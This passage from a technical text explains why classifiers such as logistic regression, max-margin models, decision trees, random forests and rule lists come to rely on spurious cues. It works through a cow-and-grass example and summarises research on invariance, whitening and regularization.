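If the models again have only two features, but the grass cue is correct just 80 per cent of the time in training, its weight falls to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This is below the outline's 1.73, so every model follows the outline when the two disagree, and accuracy is 85 per cent on all three kinds of farm.

The logistic regression still uses the grass for its probabilities. When it detects an outline, it gives a 96 per cent probability of a cow if there is grass and 59 per cent if there isn't. On farms where the grass is right only 20 per cent of the time, the correct figures are reversed. Someone who automatically accepts predictions above 90 per cent and checks the rest by hand would therefore accept the less reliable predictions and check the more reliable ones. A test that only counts correct decisions would not reveal this problem.

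*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar pair of cases. When the core feature is right 75 per cent of the time and the cue 80 to 90 per cent, the best rule for the training data follows the cue, and that rule is wrong 90 per cent of the time once the cue reverses. When the core feature is right 90 per cent of the time and the cue 75 to 80 per cent, adding the cue changes the rule's confidence but not its decisions.

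Decisions can therefore change abruptly as a cue gets stronger, even though the weights change smoothly. If the grass cue gives the right answer in 84 per cent of the training photographs, the model is right 85 per cent of the time on farms where the cue is reversed. If the cue gives the right answer in 86 per cent, the model is right only 14 per cent of the time on the corresponding farms. Two hospitals or farms with almost identical records could therefore get models that behave very differently after conditions change.

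### Why every accurate learner uses the cue

The four learners use very different procedures but share this weakness because they all approximate the probability of the label given the features. In these data, that probability depends on the grass.

The argument applies to any learner. No rule that uses only the outline can be right more than 85 per cent of the time on farms like the training farms, so any model that does better must be using the grass. Ignoring the grass also limits how well a model can predict probabilities. The average uncertainty about the label is 0.61 bits given the outline alone and 0.21 bits given both the outline and the grass. A learner that ignores the grass can't remove this 0.40-bit difference, however many photographs it trains on. With the weaker cue, the difference is still 0.15 bits, although the grass no longer affects any decision.

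More generally, if a cue carries information about the label that the core features lack, any learner that approaches the most accurate rule for the training distribution will use the cue, whether the learner is a sum, a chain of conditions or a deep network. A learner avoids the cue only if it falls short of that rule, for example because it is too small to include the cue or because somebody has removed the cue.

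Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the mathematical version for independent yes-or-no features and balanced labels. Their setting is a committee of experts, each of whom is right with a known probability p, and the best decision weights each expert's vote by ln(p/(1−p)). They credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The proof pairs each situation with its opposite. A cow for which both features are right looks exactly like another animal for which both are wrong, because in either case the model sees an outline and grass. It can't be right about both, so the best it can do is side with the more probable one:

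- both features right (80.75 per cent) or both wrong (0.75 per cent)
- only the grass right (14.25 per cent) or only the outline right (4.25 per cent)

Taking the larger number from each pair gives 95 per cent, which no rule of any kind can beat.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a case where both features are continuous measurements with random noise, rather than yes-or-no values, and the most accurate classifier must still use the cue.

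An experiment with a neural network gave results close to the calculation. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. The digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75 per cent of the time, and its colour did so 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in the other. A rule based on colour alone would score 85 per cent on the two sets together and 10 per cent on test images with the colours reversed. The network scored 87.4 and 17.1 per cent. The extra 2.4 points in training presumably come from fitting chance patterns, since no rule could be expected to exceed 85 per cent on new images of the same kind. A perfect learner with the same training data would have scored lower than the network on the test images, so the network's poor score there is not evidence of excess reliance on colour.

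### When using the cue is right

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. By that definition, using the grass as a cue is fine on the farms where the photographs were taken. A farmer sorting next month's pictures from the same cameras would lose ten points of accuracy by using only the outline.

The two-feature models are right as often as the grass is, so they beat the outline as long as the grass is right more than 85 per cent of the time in use. Under the same condition, the full model, which uses the grass and three body features, beats a model using only those body features. If one photograph in nine came from a reversed farm and the rest from familiar ones, the two-feature models would only match the outline. Their average accuracy would also hide the fact that they misclassified nearly every photograph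 from the reversed farms.

The farmer can't tell from the training data which situation to expect. Data from several places can help, because the strength of a cue may vary between them. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a second network to find a rule that was optimal in both of their training sets, and it scored 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent with the colours reversed. But the method is not dependable. In Kamath and colleagues' second case, a practical version had a squared-error loss of 0.38 after the reversal, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training.

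The grass carries as much information on the reversed farms as before, so a weight of −2.94 would restore the full 95 per cent. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that a model can make such a correction without labels from the new place, by using its predictions from the stable features as provisional labels. In the example, the majority of the three body features is right 93.9 per cent of the time. On a reversed farm the grass would agree with that majority in only 10.5 per cent of photographs, which implies that the grass is right in 5 per cent. The method requires knowing which features are stable, and the proof assumes that the stable and unstable features fail independently.

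The example depends heavily on that same assumption. In real photographs, fog or distance would obscure the outline, the head and the coat together. If the three always failed together, they would be no more useful than one feature, and the full model would fall back to 95, 50 and 5 per cent. The example also assumes that the core features are equally reliable everywhere, that both kinds of error are equally serious, and that there are enough photographs to estimate the weights exactly.

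It also matters that the core features are imperfect, because the optimal weight on a cue is zero when a core feature is always right. Optimal reliance therefore can't explain why some models use a cue even when a core feature alone would give every right answer. Linear classifiers sometimes do this too.

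## Why linear classifiers use cues they do not need

Several theorems show when a linear classifier gives weight to a cue even though the core feature alone would be enough. They differ in their assumptions about the data and the fitting method.

### A cue on a larger scale

Suppose the outline feature is +1 for every cow and −1 for every other animal, while the grass feature is +5 and −5 respectively. Either feature alone separates the classes. Any weights for which w₁ + 5w₂ is positive classify every photograph correctly, so the training data give no reason to choose one such set of weights over another.

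Logistic regression alone doesn't determine which perfect rule is chosen. Doubling the weights of any perfect rule improves the fit by moving every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1, so no set of weights is best. In practice, people add an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, or adjust the weights in small steps by gradient descent and eventually stop. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that both methods approach the max-margin classifier, the first as the penalty shrinks towards zero and the second as the number of steps grows without limit.

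An example's margin is its score counted in the direction of the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Here that means

minimise w₁² + w₂² subject to w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1,

and the solution is w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26. The outline supplies 1/26 of the score and the grass supplies 25/26. The grass gets most of the work because it is cheap. Reaching a score of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the outline but only 0.2 on the grass, and squaring makes that a 25-fold difference in cost.

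If the grass reverses, each photograph's margin becomes 1/26 − 25/26, and the classifier gets every one wrong. Standardizing the features (subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation) puts both at ±1. Each then supplies half the score, so reversing the grass leaves a score of zero. Without standardizing, the classifier's reliance on grass depends on the units, and recording the grass in square centimetres instead of square metres would multiply its scale by 10,000. The difference in scale helps the user when the core feature has the larger one.

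### One counterexample can remove the cue

If we add a single photograph of a cow off the grass, with an outline value of +1 and a grass value of −5, the weights must satisfy both w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest norm is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The classifier therefore ignores grass, even if grass predicts the label correctly in the other 999 photographs, because the max-margin solution depends on which kinds of example occur, not how many there are of each.

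Nagarajan and colleagues started from this puzzle. If one counterexample is enough, why do linear classifiers use cues in data sets with many counterexamples? To rule out the easy answers, they restricted themselves to tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core features always determine the label.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and in use.
- Within each class, the core features and the cue are independent.
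- The cue takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The cue is a separate input and does not mix with the core features.

The first condition rules out optimal reliance, which explained the imperfect outline, and each of the others rules out another known cause of failure. For example, suppose one input is a core feature of ±1 and the second is the sum of that feature and a cue of ±0.5 that is unrelated to the label. The second input still always has the right sign, so the max-margin classifier uses both inputs, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Its score is then 1.2 × core + 0.4 × cue, and a large enough change in the cue will cause errors. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to a camera glitch that brightens a line in one colour channel.

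Many weak cues can also outweigh a perfect core feature. If each of D independent cues is right at least 60 per cent of the time, and there are enough of them for their sum to classify every training example correctly, their combined weight (the square root of the sum of their squared weights) is at least 0.1 × √D times the weight on the core feature. With 2,500 cues and 1,000 training examples, it is at least five times the core feature's weight. The word habits in the sentence-pair data were weak cues of roughly this kind, although they were not independent.

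The simplest task that meets all five conditions has four kinds of example: majority and minority examples of each class, with a core feature of ±1. The max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight in this task, however strongly the cue predicts the label. Linear models therefore do not always rely too much on cues, and Hermann and colleagues found them relatively unbiased in their experiments.

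### Geometric skew

In real data, core features vary in strength. Some cows have much clearer outlines than others, and a larger group of photographs is more likely to include cows with unclear outlines. Suppose the weakest majority example has a core value of 0.2, the weakest minority example has a core value of 1, and the cue is ±1.

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give the weakest majority example a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier has a weight of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the cue, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 25 to 3.2. The cue increases the margins of the weak majority examples, and the core feature is strong enough in the few minority examples to outweigh the cue. But if the cue reverses, the classifier misclassifies every example with a core value below 0.4, even though the core feature always has the right sign.

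Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Let ‖w_all‖ be the length of the smallest weight vector (the square root of the sum of squared weights) that fits all the training examples using core features alone, and ‖w_min‖ the length needed for the minority group alone. With a cue of ±1, their theorem bounds the weight on the cue:

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_cue ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1

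If the minority group is as hard to fit as the whole data set, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the cue. If the minority group is much easier to fit, the lower bound approaches 1, and reversing a cue with a weight near 1 reduces every margin by almost 2. The bounds are loose, and in the example above, where the ratio is 0.2, they only place the weight between about 0.1 and 4. The simple form of the lower bound also leaves out small terms that matter if the cue has a very small scale or the core features are very easy to fit.

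Nagarajan and colleagues base the claim that minority groups are easier to fit on an observation, not on the theorem. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, the weight vector grew longer as they added training images. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they leave the explanation to future work. If they are right, this kind of excess reliance comes from the learner and the finite sample together. In the example above, one minority photograph with a core value of 0.2 would return the classifier's weights to 5 and 0.

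Nagarajan and colleagues tested the theory on a digit task that nearly met the five conditions. The classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the training images by shape. They then added a "background colour" feature of +100 or −100, whose magnitude was about a tenth of the length of the vector of shape features. They varied how often the colour matched the correct label in training, from 50 to 100 per cent. In testing, it always matched the wrong label.

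The max-margin classifier's accuracy on the reversed images fell steadily as the link between colour and label in training grew stronger. The same happened with two classes of small photographs from another collection. The theorem predicts this gradual decline, but the four-point task does not produce it. However, a classifier that separates its training digits by shape may still misclassify some new ones, so colour could add a little useful information, and a small part of the classifier's reliance on it may be optimal.

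### Statistical skew

The proofs about max-margin classifiers assume that gradient descent runs forever, but in practice training stops after a finite number of steps. Nagarajan and colleagues examined what happens when training stops earlier on the four-point task, where the max-margin classifier ignores the cue.

At the start, all the weights are zero and every example pulls on them equally, so a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time receives a strong push in one direction. Later steps correct this very slowly, because examples with large margins hardly affect the weights any more. For a loss of e^(−margin), which behaves much like the loss in logistic regression, the weights have an exact formula. If the cue is ±1 and right with probability p, then after training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the step size)

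w_core + w_cue = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core − w_cue = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The cue's weight rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never decreases. Its relative importance shrinks only because the core feature's weight keeps growing logarithmically.

| Training time t | Core weight (p = 0.95) | Cue weight (p = 0.95) | Cue relative to core (p = 0.95) | Cue relative to core (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% | 8% |
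| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 24% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% | 1% |

With the step size of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used in their test, a training time of 1,000 means a million steps. They call the effect statistical skew because it depends on how many examples follow the cue. That number does not affect the max-margin classifier.

Their general theorem covers any task that meets the five conditions, provided the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, so there is no geometric skew. It also assumes that the weights start at zero and the steps are infinitely small. The cue's share of the score then shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. The factor multiplying 1/ln t is zero for an uninformative cue and grows with the strength of the cue's link to the label.

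In the four-point task, this excess reliance causes no errors. If the cue reverses, the margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is always positive, so the classifier is less confident but still right. At t = 1,000, the cue would have to become more than four times as strong as in training to change a decision. Statistical skew matters more when some examples have weak core features or when the cue's scale changes.

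To separate the two kinds of skew in neural networks, the researchers started with a balanced data set and duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. Duplication does not change the geometry, but networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the cue.

An L2 penalty has a similar effect to stopping early. For the four-point task with p = 0.95, logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared weights gives the core feature a weight of 2.25 and the cue a weight of 1.07. Reducing the penalty coefficient to 0.0001 changes these weights to 5.93 and 1.26. The cue's weight falls from 48 to 21 per cent of the core feature's, and this ratio reaches zero only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

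### Memorizing the exceptions

Many data sets have more features than examples, and most of those features are unrelated to the label. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, show how a linear classifier can use such noise to fit training examples it would otherwise get wrong. An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training label.

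When there are enough noise features, each training example has its own random pattern that barely overlaps with the others. A classifier can correct its prediction for one example by adding weight along that example's pattern, with almost no effect on its other predictions. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing the example. Memorizing increases the sum of squared weights, which the max-margin classifier minimizes, so it favours rules that leave few examples to memorize.

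In one setting, the core feature and the cue are both noisy measurements, but the cue is more precise. It measures an attribute that usually agrees with the label, such as the background of a photograph. A classifier that relies on the cue has to memorize only the minority of examples where the attribute and the label disagree, so its sum of squared weights grows with the size of that minority. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all the examples, because that feature is noisier. When the minority is small enough, relying on the cue gives a smaller sum of squared weights.

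The theorem makes this precise for an extreme case with at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them. The noise in the core feature has a variance of at least 1, the cue is almost free of noise, and the examples' random patterns are not too large. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. In a comparable case with unlimited data and no noise features, logistic regression misclassifies less than a quarter of every group if the modeller gives each group equal total weight in training.

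Equal weighting does not help an overparameterized classifier, because once a model can fit every example, giving some examples more weight in the loss leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. In simulations with 3,000 examples, where the cue matched the label in 90 per cent of cases, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent. For the largest models, this error levelled off at around 55 per cent, although their average error was lower. Logistic regression showed the same pattern on features from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the cue. Worst-group error was 26.6 per cent with 90 random features and at least 42.4 per cent for models large enough to fit every training label.

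Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size helped, because it left fewer examples that a rule based on core features would have to memorize. For Waterbirds, this left only 4.6 per cent of the training data, but larger models then did better on the worst group instead of worse.

In the simulation, the large models rely on the cue too much only by the standard of equally weighted groups, where the cue has no link with the label and the best possible error is 16 per cent. In the most accurate rule for the data as collected, the cue raises or lowers the log-odds by ln 9, or 2.20, while the core features contribute 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. That rule would get 54 per cent of the minority group wrong, almost the same as the large models did. The results are good evidence that reweighting fails in large linear models, but weaker evidence that such models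 use a cue more than the collected data justify.

But noise features can cause excess reliance on the cue even when the core feature is perfect. In one example, there are 900 majority and 100 minority examples, with a core feature of exactly ±1, a cue of ±5, and a separate noise pattern of squared length 400 for each example. Using the core feature alone requires a sum of squared weights of 1, which the max-margin classifier reduces to 0.48. The core feature contributes 0.48 to each training example's margin, the cue adds 0.41 for the majority and subtracts 0.41 for the minority, and the noise makes up the rest of the required margin of 1. New examples have different noise, so their average margin is 0.89 in the majority and only 0.07 in the minority, and random variation will make the classifier get many new minority examples wrong. If the cue is ±1, the minority's average margin rises to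 0.33. If the groups are equal in size, the cue gets no weight.

### Large margins and equal margins

The loss in logistic regression, also called cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so training can reduce it further by enlarging the margins of examples that the model already classifies correctly. A useful cue enlarges the margins of the majority, and the resulting drop in loss can outweigh the increase on a small minority.

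Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, argue that equal margins are preferable when data contain misleading cues. Holstege and colleagues restate their theorem for a perfect core feature, a cue and normally distributed noise features. If the model has fewer features than training examples and gives every example the same positive margin, it must rely on the core feature alone. Using the cue would raise the margins of majority examples and lower those of minority examples. The noise features would then have to cancel the difference exactly in every example, which random noise cannot do when examples outnumber features. The theorem also requires minority examples in the training sample, because without them the cue alone could give equal margins.

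Without the limit on the number of features, equal margins are not evidence that the classifier has ignored the cue. In the example with 1,000 separate noise patterns, every training example has a margin of exactly 1, yet the cue supplies 0.41 of the score. With that much noise, the classifier can equalize the margins by memorizing.

### When the penalty creates the reliance

Ordinary linear regression uses a squared loss, which penalizes a prediction for overshooting its target as well as falling short. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study this method when the target depends only on the core features and random noise, and the cue is merely correlated with those features. They measure reliance on the cue by combining the cue from one example with the core features from another and checking whether the model's prediction still varies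 with the first example's label.

Without a penalty, this measure is zero on average over the random label noise if the data determine the weights uniquely, which requires at least as many examples as features. The fitted weights then equal the true weights, which are zero on the cue, plus an error that comes only from the label noise. For any particular sample, the remaining reliance on the cue is small if there are many features and far more examples than features.

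An L2 penalty changes this. For normally distributed features and a sample size proportional to the number of features, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the measure approaches

θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features (their variances and how they vary together), I is the identity matrix and P keeps only the part that belongs to the cue. The effective penalty τ depends on the chosen penalty, the covariances and the sample size. At τ = 0 the expression is zero.

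The smallest case has one core feature with a true weight of 1 and one cue, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. With a large sample, a change of one standard deviation in each feature moves the prediction by these amounts:

| Effective penalty τ | Core, with cue on the same scale | Cue on the same scale | Core, with cue on five times the scale | Cue on five times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
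| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The penalty grows with the weight on the core feature, and the correlated cue can replace part of that weight. If the cue has a larger scale than the core feature, it needs a smaller weight for the same effect, so it dominates the prediction.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same distribution lies in a range where reliance on the cue is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on held-out data, as is usual, will therefore produce a model that relies partly on the cue. When the sample is limited and noisy, this reliance improves predictions as long as the cue stays linked to the core features.

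The regression theorem is consistent with the results for logistic regression, where removing the penalty leads to the max-margin classifier and the cue can keep a large weight. The theorem assumes that the data determine the weights uniquely, so there is only one solution to find. When the classes are separable, infinitely many rules classify the data perfectly, and the preference for small weights determines which one the fitting method selects, even as the penalty approaches zero.

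Sagawa and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty reduced the error on the worst group in overparameterized models, whereas a penalty introduces the cue in Bombari and Mondelli's regression. The results probably differ because Sagawa and colleagues gave the minority group extra weight. A strong penalty keeps the model from memorizing every example, so the extra weight starts to have an effect. The penalty alone would not push the classifier towards the core feature. Advice to use more or less regularization against shortcuts is therefore of little use without details such as how the groups are weighted.

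### Removing the advantage of scale

Holstege and colleagues describe the effect of scale in a general form. Any data set has directions in which the examples vary a lot and directions in which they vary little. If λₖ is the variance along direction k and vₖ is the classifier's weight after rescaling each direction to a variance of 1, the sum of squared weights that the max-margin classifier minimises is

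Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

Using a direction with a large variance adds little to the penalty, so the classifier tends to use such directions, whatever they represent. The L2 penalty in logistic regression has the same form, so it produces the same tendency.

Whitening the data removes this effect. It centres the data, removes the correlations between features and gives every direction a variance of 1, whereas standardising adjusts each feature separately and leaves the correlations in place. After whitening, the max-margin classifier minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or above. This discourages margins that are larger than necessary, which connects whitening with the argument for equal margins. For the regression in the table above, whitening before applying the penalty would give the cue a weight of 0 and the core feature a weight of 1/(1 + τ).

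However, whitening can't separate features that always agree. In the opening example, the outline and the grass agree in every photograph, so the data vary in only one direction. Whitening leaves the weights at 1/26 and 5/26, so standardizing helps more there. Whitening needs minority examples, where the features disagree, although nobody has to label them.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening in a simulation with 1,000 training examples, in which the cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The core feature was ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it was almost always enough to predict the label. The cue had the same precision but five times the scale, and the number of noise features varied. In the test data, the cue was unrelated to the label. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the cue and did poorly on the minority groups. With whitening, accuracy was nearly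 perfect in every group when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still far better than without whitening when there were more.

These results used a corrected estimate of the variances. With the raw estimates, whitening did badly when there were about as many noise features as examples, because some directions then appear to have almost no variance and rescaling greatly amplifies their noise.

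The accompanying theorem covers raw whitening when there are more noise features than examples, the classes are of equal size and the sample grows without limit. For the values in the simulation, the core feature's contribution to the score approaches 0.97 and the cue's approaches 0.02. For a sample of 1,000 with 2,000 noise features, the formula whose limit the proof takes gives about 0.64 and 0.28. Raw whitening would therefore reduce reliance on the cue at this sample size but not eliminate it.

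### Linear probes on image and text data

A linear probe is a logistic regression that uses a neural network's internal activations as its features. Holstege and colleagues fitted probes with an L2 penalty on three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the probe distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is a background of water or land. In CelebA, it recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the cue is gender. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis. The minority groups can be tiny, as in Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

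Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardizing. Standardizing therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with no preprocessing, although it had reduced reliance on the cue in the two-feature example. Network activations are highly correlated, so rescaling each one separately can leave the cue with an advantage or even increase that advantage. Whitening also improved results on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant.

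The probes' weights partly fit the explanation. Without preprocessing, they lined up with the directions of largest variance, and whitening moved them to directions with much less variance. This also happened on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy hardly changed. A high-variance direction isn't necessarily a cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense and may even be needed to judge some sentence pairs. If the core feature has the larger variance, whitening removes an advantage that was helping the user.

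Holstege and colleagues also combined whitening with three existing methods for reducing reliance on cues. Whitening improved two of them on Waterbirds, but most of the other differences were not significant, and in one case it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points. The likely reason is that these methods had already moved the probes away from the high-variance directions.

The experiments show that part of a probe's reliance on a cue comes from how people fit the probe, since changing the preprocessing changed the result with the same network and images. They don't show how much of the original reliance was excess. The networks had been fine-tuned on data containing the same cues, which may have given the background a larger variance in the activations than it would have in other measurements. A logistic regression on a hospital's records would not inherit features from a network, but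 someone would still have to choose the units of its features, which affect their variance.

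## How trees, rule lists and additive models choose among related features

Unlike a linear classifier, a decision tree has no weights to keep small, so the units of a feature do not affect it. To split on a numerical feature, the algorithm tries cutpoints between the observed values, and only the order of those values matters. Recording the area of grass in square centimetres instead of square metres changes the cutpoint, but the same photographs fall on each side of it.

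When the outline was ±1 and the grass ±5, and both always agreed with the label, the max-margin classifier took 25/26 of its score from the grass. The two features tie as splits for a decision tree, because either one gains one bit of information. The tree splits on one of them, perhaps whichever column comes first, and never uses the other, because the first split already separates the classes. If the grass later has the opposite sign from the label, the tree gets every photograph right or every photograph wrong, depending on how the software broke the tie.

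This protection applies when a feature's units change, but not when the measurements used to compute it change. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values from which they computed their features, which changed more than the features' units. On the stretched problems, R² was 0.23 with those features and 0.66 with features computed from the ranks of the values.

### Features with many values

Trees favour features that can be split in many places. Suppose there are eight photographs, four of cows and four of other animals. The animal's outline classifies three of each correctly, so splitting on it gains 0.19 bits. Each photograph also has its own random serial number. The outline can divide the photographs in only one way, while the serial number can divide them in seven, one between each pair of neighbouring numbers.

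If the two lowest serial numbers belong to the same class, or the two highest do, some cut on the serial number gains at least 0.31 bits. This happens in 46 of the 70 possible orders of the classes, so in 66 per cent of such samples a meaningless number gains more than a feature that is right three quarters of the time. An algorithm that makes a separate branch for every value would always choose the serial number, because each branch would hold a single photograph and the gain would be one bit.

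When a tree uses two-way cuts, the advantage of features with many distinct values shrinks as the data grow. For the 800 photographs in the earlier example, the best cut on a random serial number would seldom gain much more than 0.01 bits, compared with 0.39 for the outline. But the advantage returns lower in the tree, where each branch holds few examples. The patient numbers in the 2008 breast cancer contest had this advantage and also a real link with the label.

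A feature with k unordered categories can be divided in two in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways. That is one way for two categories, seven for four and 524,287 for twenty. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated data sets of 120 examples with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature carried any information about the outcome, standard random forests selected the features with more categories more often.

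The researchers then made the two-category feature informative. In the strongest version, the label was positive for 30 per cent of examples in one category and 70 per cent in the other, so the best possible error rate was 30 per cent. Standard forests averaged an error rate of 40.3 per cent over 1,000 simulations. An alternative forest, which chooses each feature using a significance test that accounts for how many categories the feature has, had an error rate of 33.8 per cent.

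The alternative forest also trained each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement. The usual resampling with replacement duplicates some examples, which exaggerates chance associations, especially for features with many categories.

The optimal weight on the uninformative features was zero, so the standard forests' use of them was excess reliance, caused by the learner and the small sample together. Those features were noise, so an ordinary test on new data reveals the damage. Excess reliance on a many-valued cue, such as a hospital code, would be harder to detect because using the cue would improve the model's score on that test.

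A forest's preference for features with many possible split points also distorts the Gini importance, a common summary of how much each feature contributed to the forest's splits. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) corrects the summary for this bias. The correction helps people who use a forest to find relevant features, but it doesn't change how an ordinary forest chooses its splits.

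### Masking

Once a tree has split on a cue, a related core feature can look almost useless. In the 800 photographs, splitting on the outline would gain 0.39 bits at the root but only 0.08 after a split on the grass. Zeng, Bayir and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transfer Random Forest*, describe the same problem with adverts on a search page. The search engine puts relevant adverts near the top, so position predicts clicks partly because it reflects relevance. If a tree splits on position first, the importance of relevance becomes hard to detect within each branch.

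Masking can also hide a shortcut cue, if the tree splits on the core feature at the root. The tree usually splits on the better predictor in the training data, but a feature can also look useful merely because it is correlated with an informative one. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that the trees in a forest tend to be built with correlated predictors.

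Each split also leaves less data for the minority group. In the example with three body features, the outline, head and coat are each right 85 per cent of the time, and grass is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose every leaf must hold at least 20 photographs. With 800 training photographs, the tree splits on grass first, leaving 400 photographs without grass, 20 of which show cows. About 74 of the 400 show a cow's outline, and about 23 of those also show a cow's head. Cows outnumber other animals among these 23 by roughly 14 to 9, so the tree labels them all as cows despite the missing grass. Similarly, among the photographs with grass, it labels those with neither a cow's outline nor a cow's head as other animals.

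With 400 training photographs, the group of 23 shrinks to 11 or 12, which is too small to form a leaf, so the tree classifies every photograph by the grass.

| Training photographs | Familiar farms | Grass reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.5% | 73.5% |
| 400 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Logistic regression estimates each weight from all 400 photographs, so it does not run out of data in this way. Its estimates would be noisier than with 800, but it could still give the body features more combined weight than the grass.

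### What random feature sampling changes

A random forest considers only some of the features at each split, so a cue cannot be the root split of every tree. The effect depends on how many features each split considers. Suppose each tree makes a single split and the forest averages the proportions of cows in the leaves. *ShadowVIMP*, a paper on selecting variables with forests, describes this averaging as one of the two usual ways to combine trees, along with majority voting.

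| Features considered per split | Trees that use the grass | Familiar farms | Grass reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | all | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Two | half | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| One | a quarter | 97.8% | 63.3% |

With two candidate features per split, half the trees use a body feature, but the forest's prediction still matches the grass on every photograph because the grass moves the average by 0.225 and the three body features together move it by only 0.175. With one candidate feature per split, the body features can outweigh the grass if all three agree.

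Larger trees reduce the difference. If every path in every tree splits on all four features, the trees all have the same sixteen leaves, so the order of the splits no longer matters.

Randomly sampling features at each split can also favour the cue. Message headers, for example, can supply many words that identify the class. If ten columns hold cues and one holds the core feature, a split that considers three of the eleven will include the core feature only 27 per cent of the time.

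### Rule lists and the length penalty

A penalty on each rule forces the search to choose among features that predict about equally well. Angelino and colleagues fitted rule lists to their data on reoffending ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. With a penalty of λ = 0.02, all ten lists had the same single rule, which predicted that anyone with more than three prior offences would reoffend.

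With λ = 0.01, every list kept that rule. Five lists also added a rule for men with a juvenile record. The other five added a rule for men aged 18 to 20, and two of these also had a rule for people aged 21 to 22 with two or three priors. With λ = 0.005, all ten lists used the rules about age, and none used the juvenile record.

At λ = 0.01, leaving out a different tenth of the data was enough to switch between the two kinds of list. Angelino and colleagues describe the lists at each penalty as nearly the same apart from the order of the rules, but the difference between these two would matter a lot to a user who objects to scoring people by their age.

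If two lists tie for the best score, the basic algorithm returns the one it found first, because it replaces its current best list only with a strictly better one. Either list would come with a valid proof of optimality.

The penalty also limits how small an exception can be. Angelino and colleagues prove that each rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of the training examples. With λ = 0.02, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data can't have its own rule, even if that rule would always be right.

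Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, use a prior probability that favours short lists instead of a fixed penalty, which produces a probability distribution over many lists. They predicted strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from age, sex and more than 4,000 drugs and medical conditions. A single list had an AUC of 0.756. Averaging over many lists raised it to 0.775, about the same as a random forest's 0.774. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice among similar lists, but a doctor can no longer read the resulting model.

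### How additive models divide credit

An additive model can split credit between related features instead of choosing one. Suppose the outline and the grass agree in every training photograph, and together they add 2 to the log-odds when they indicate a cow. The data determine the total but not how much of it each feature contributes.

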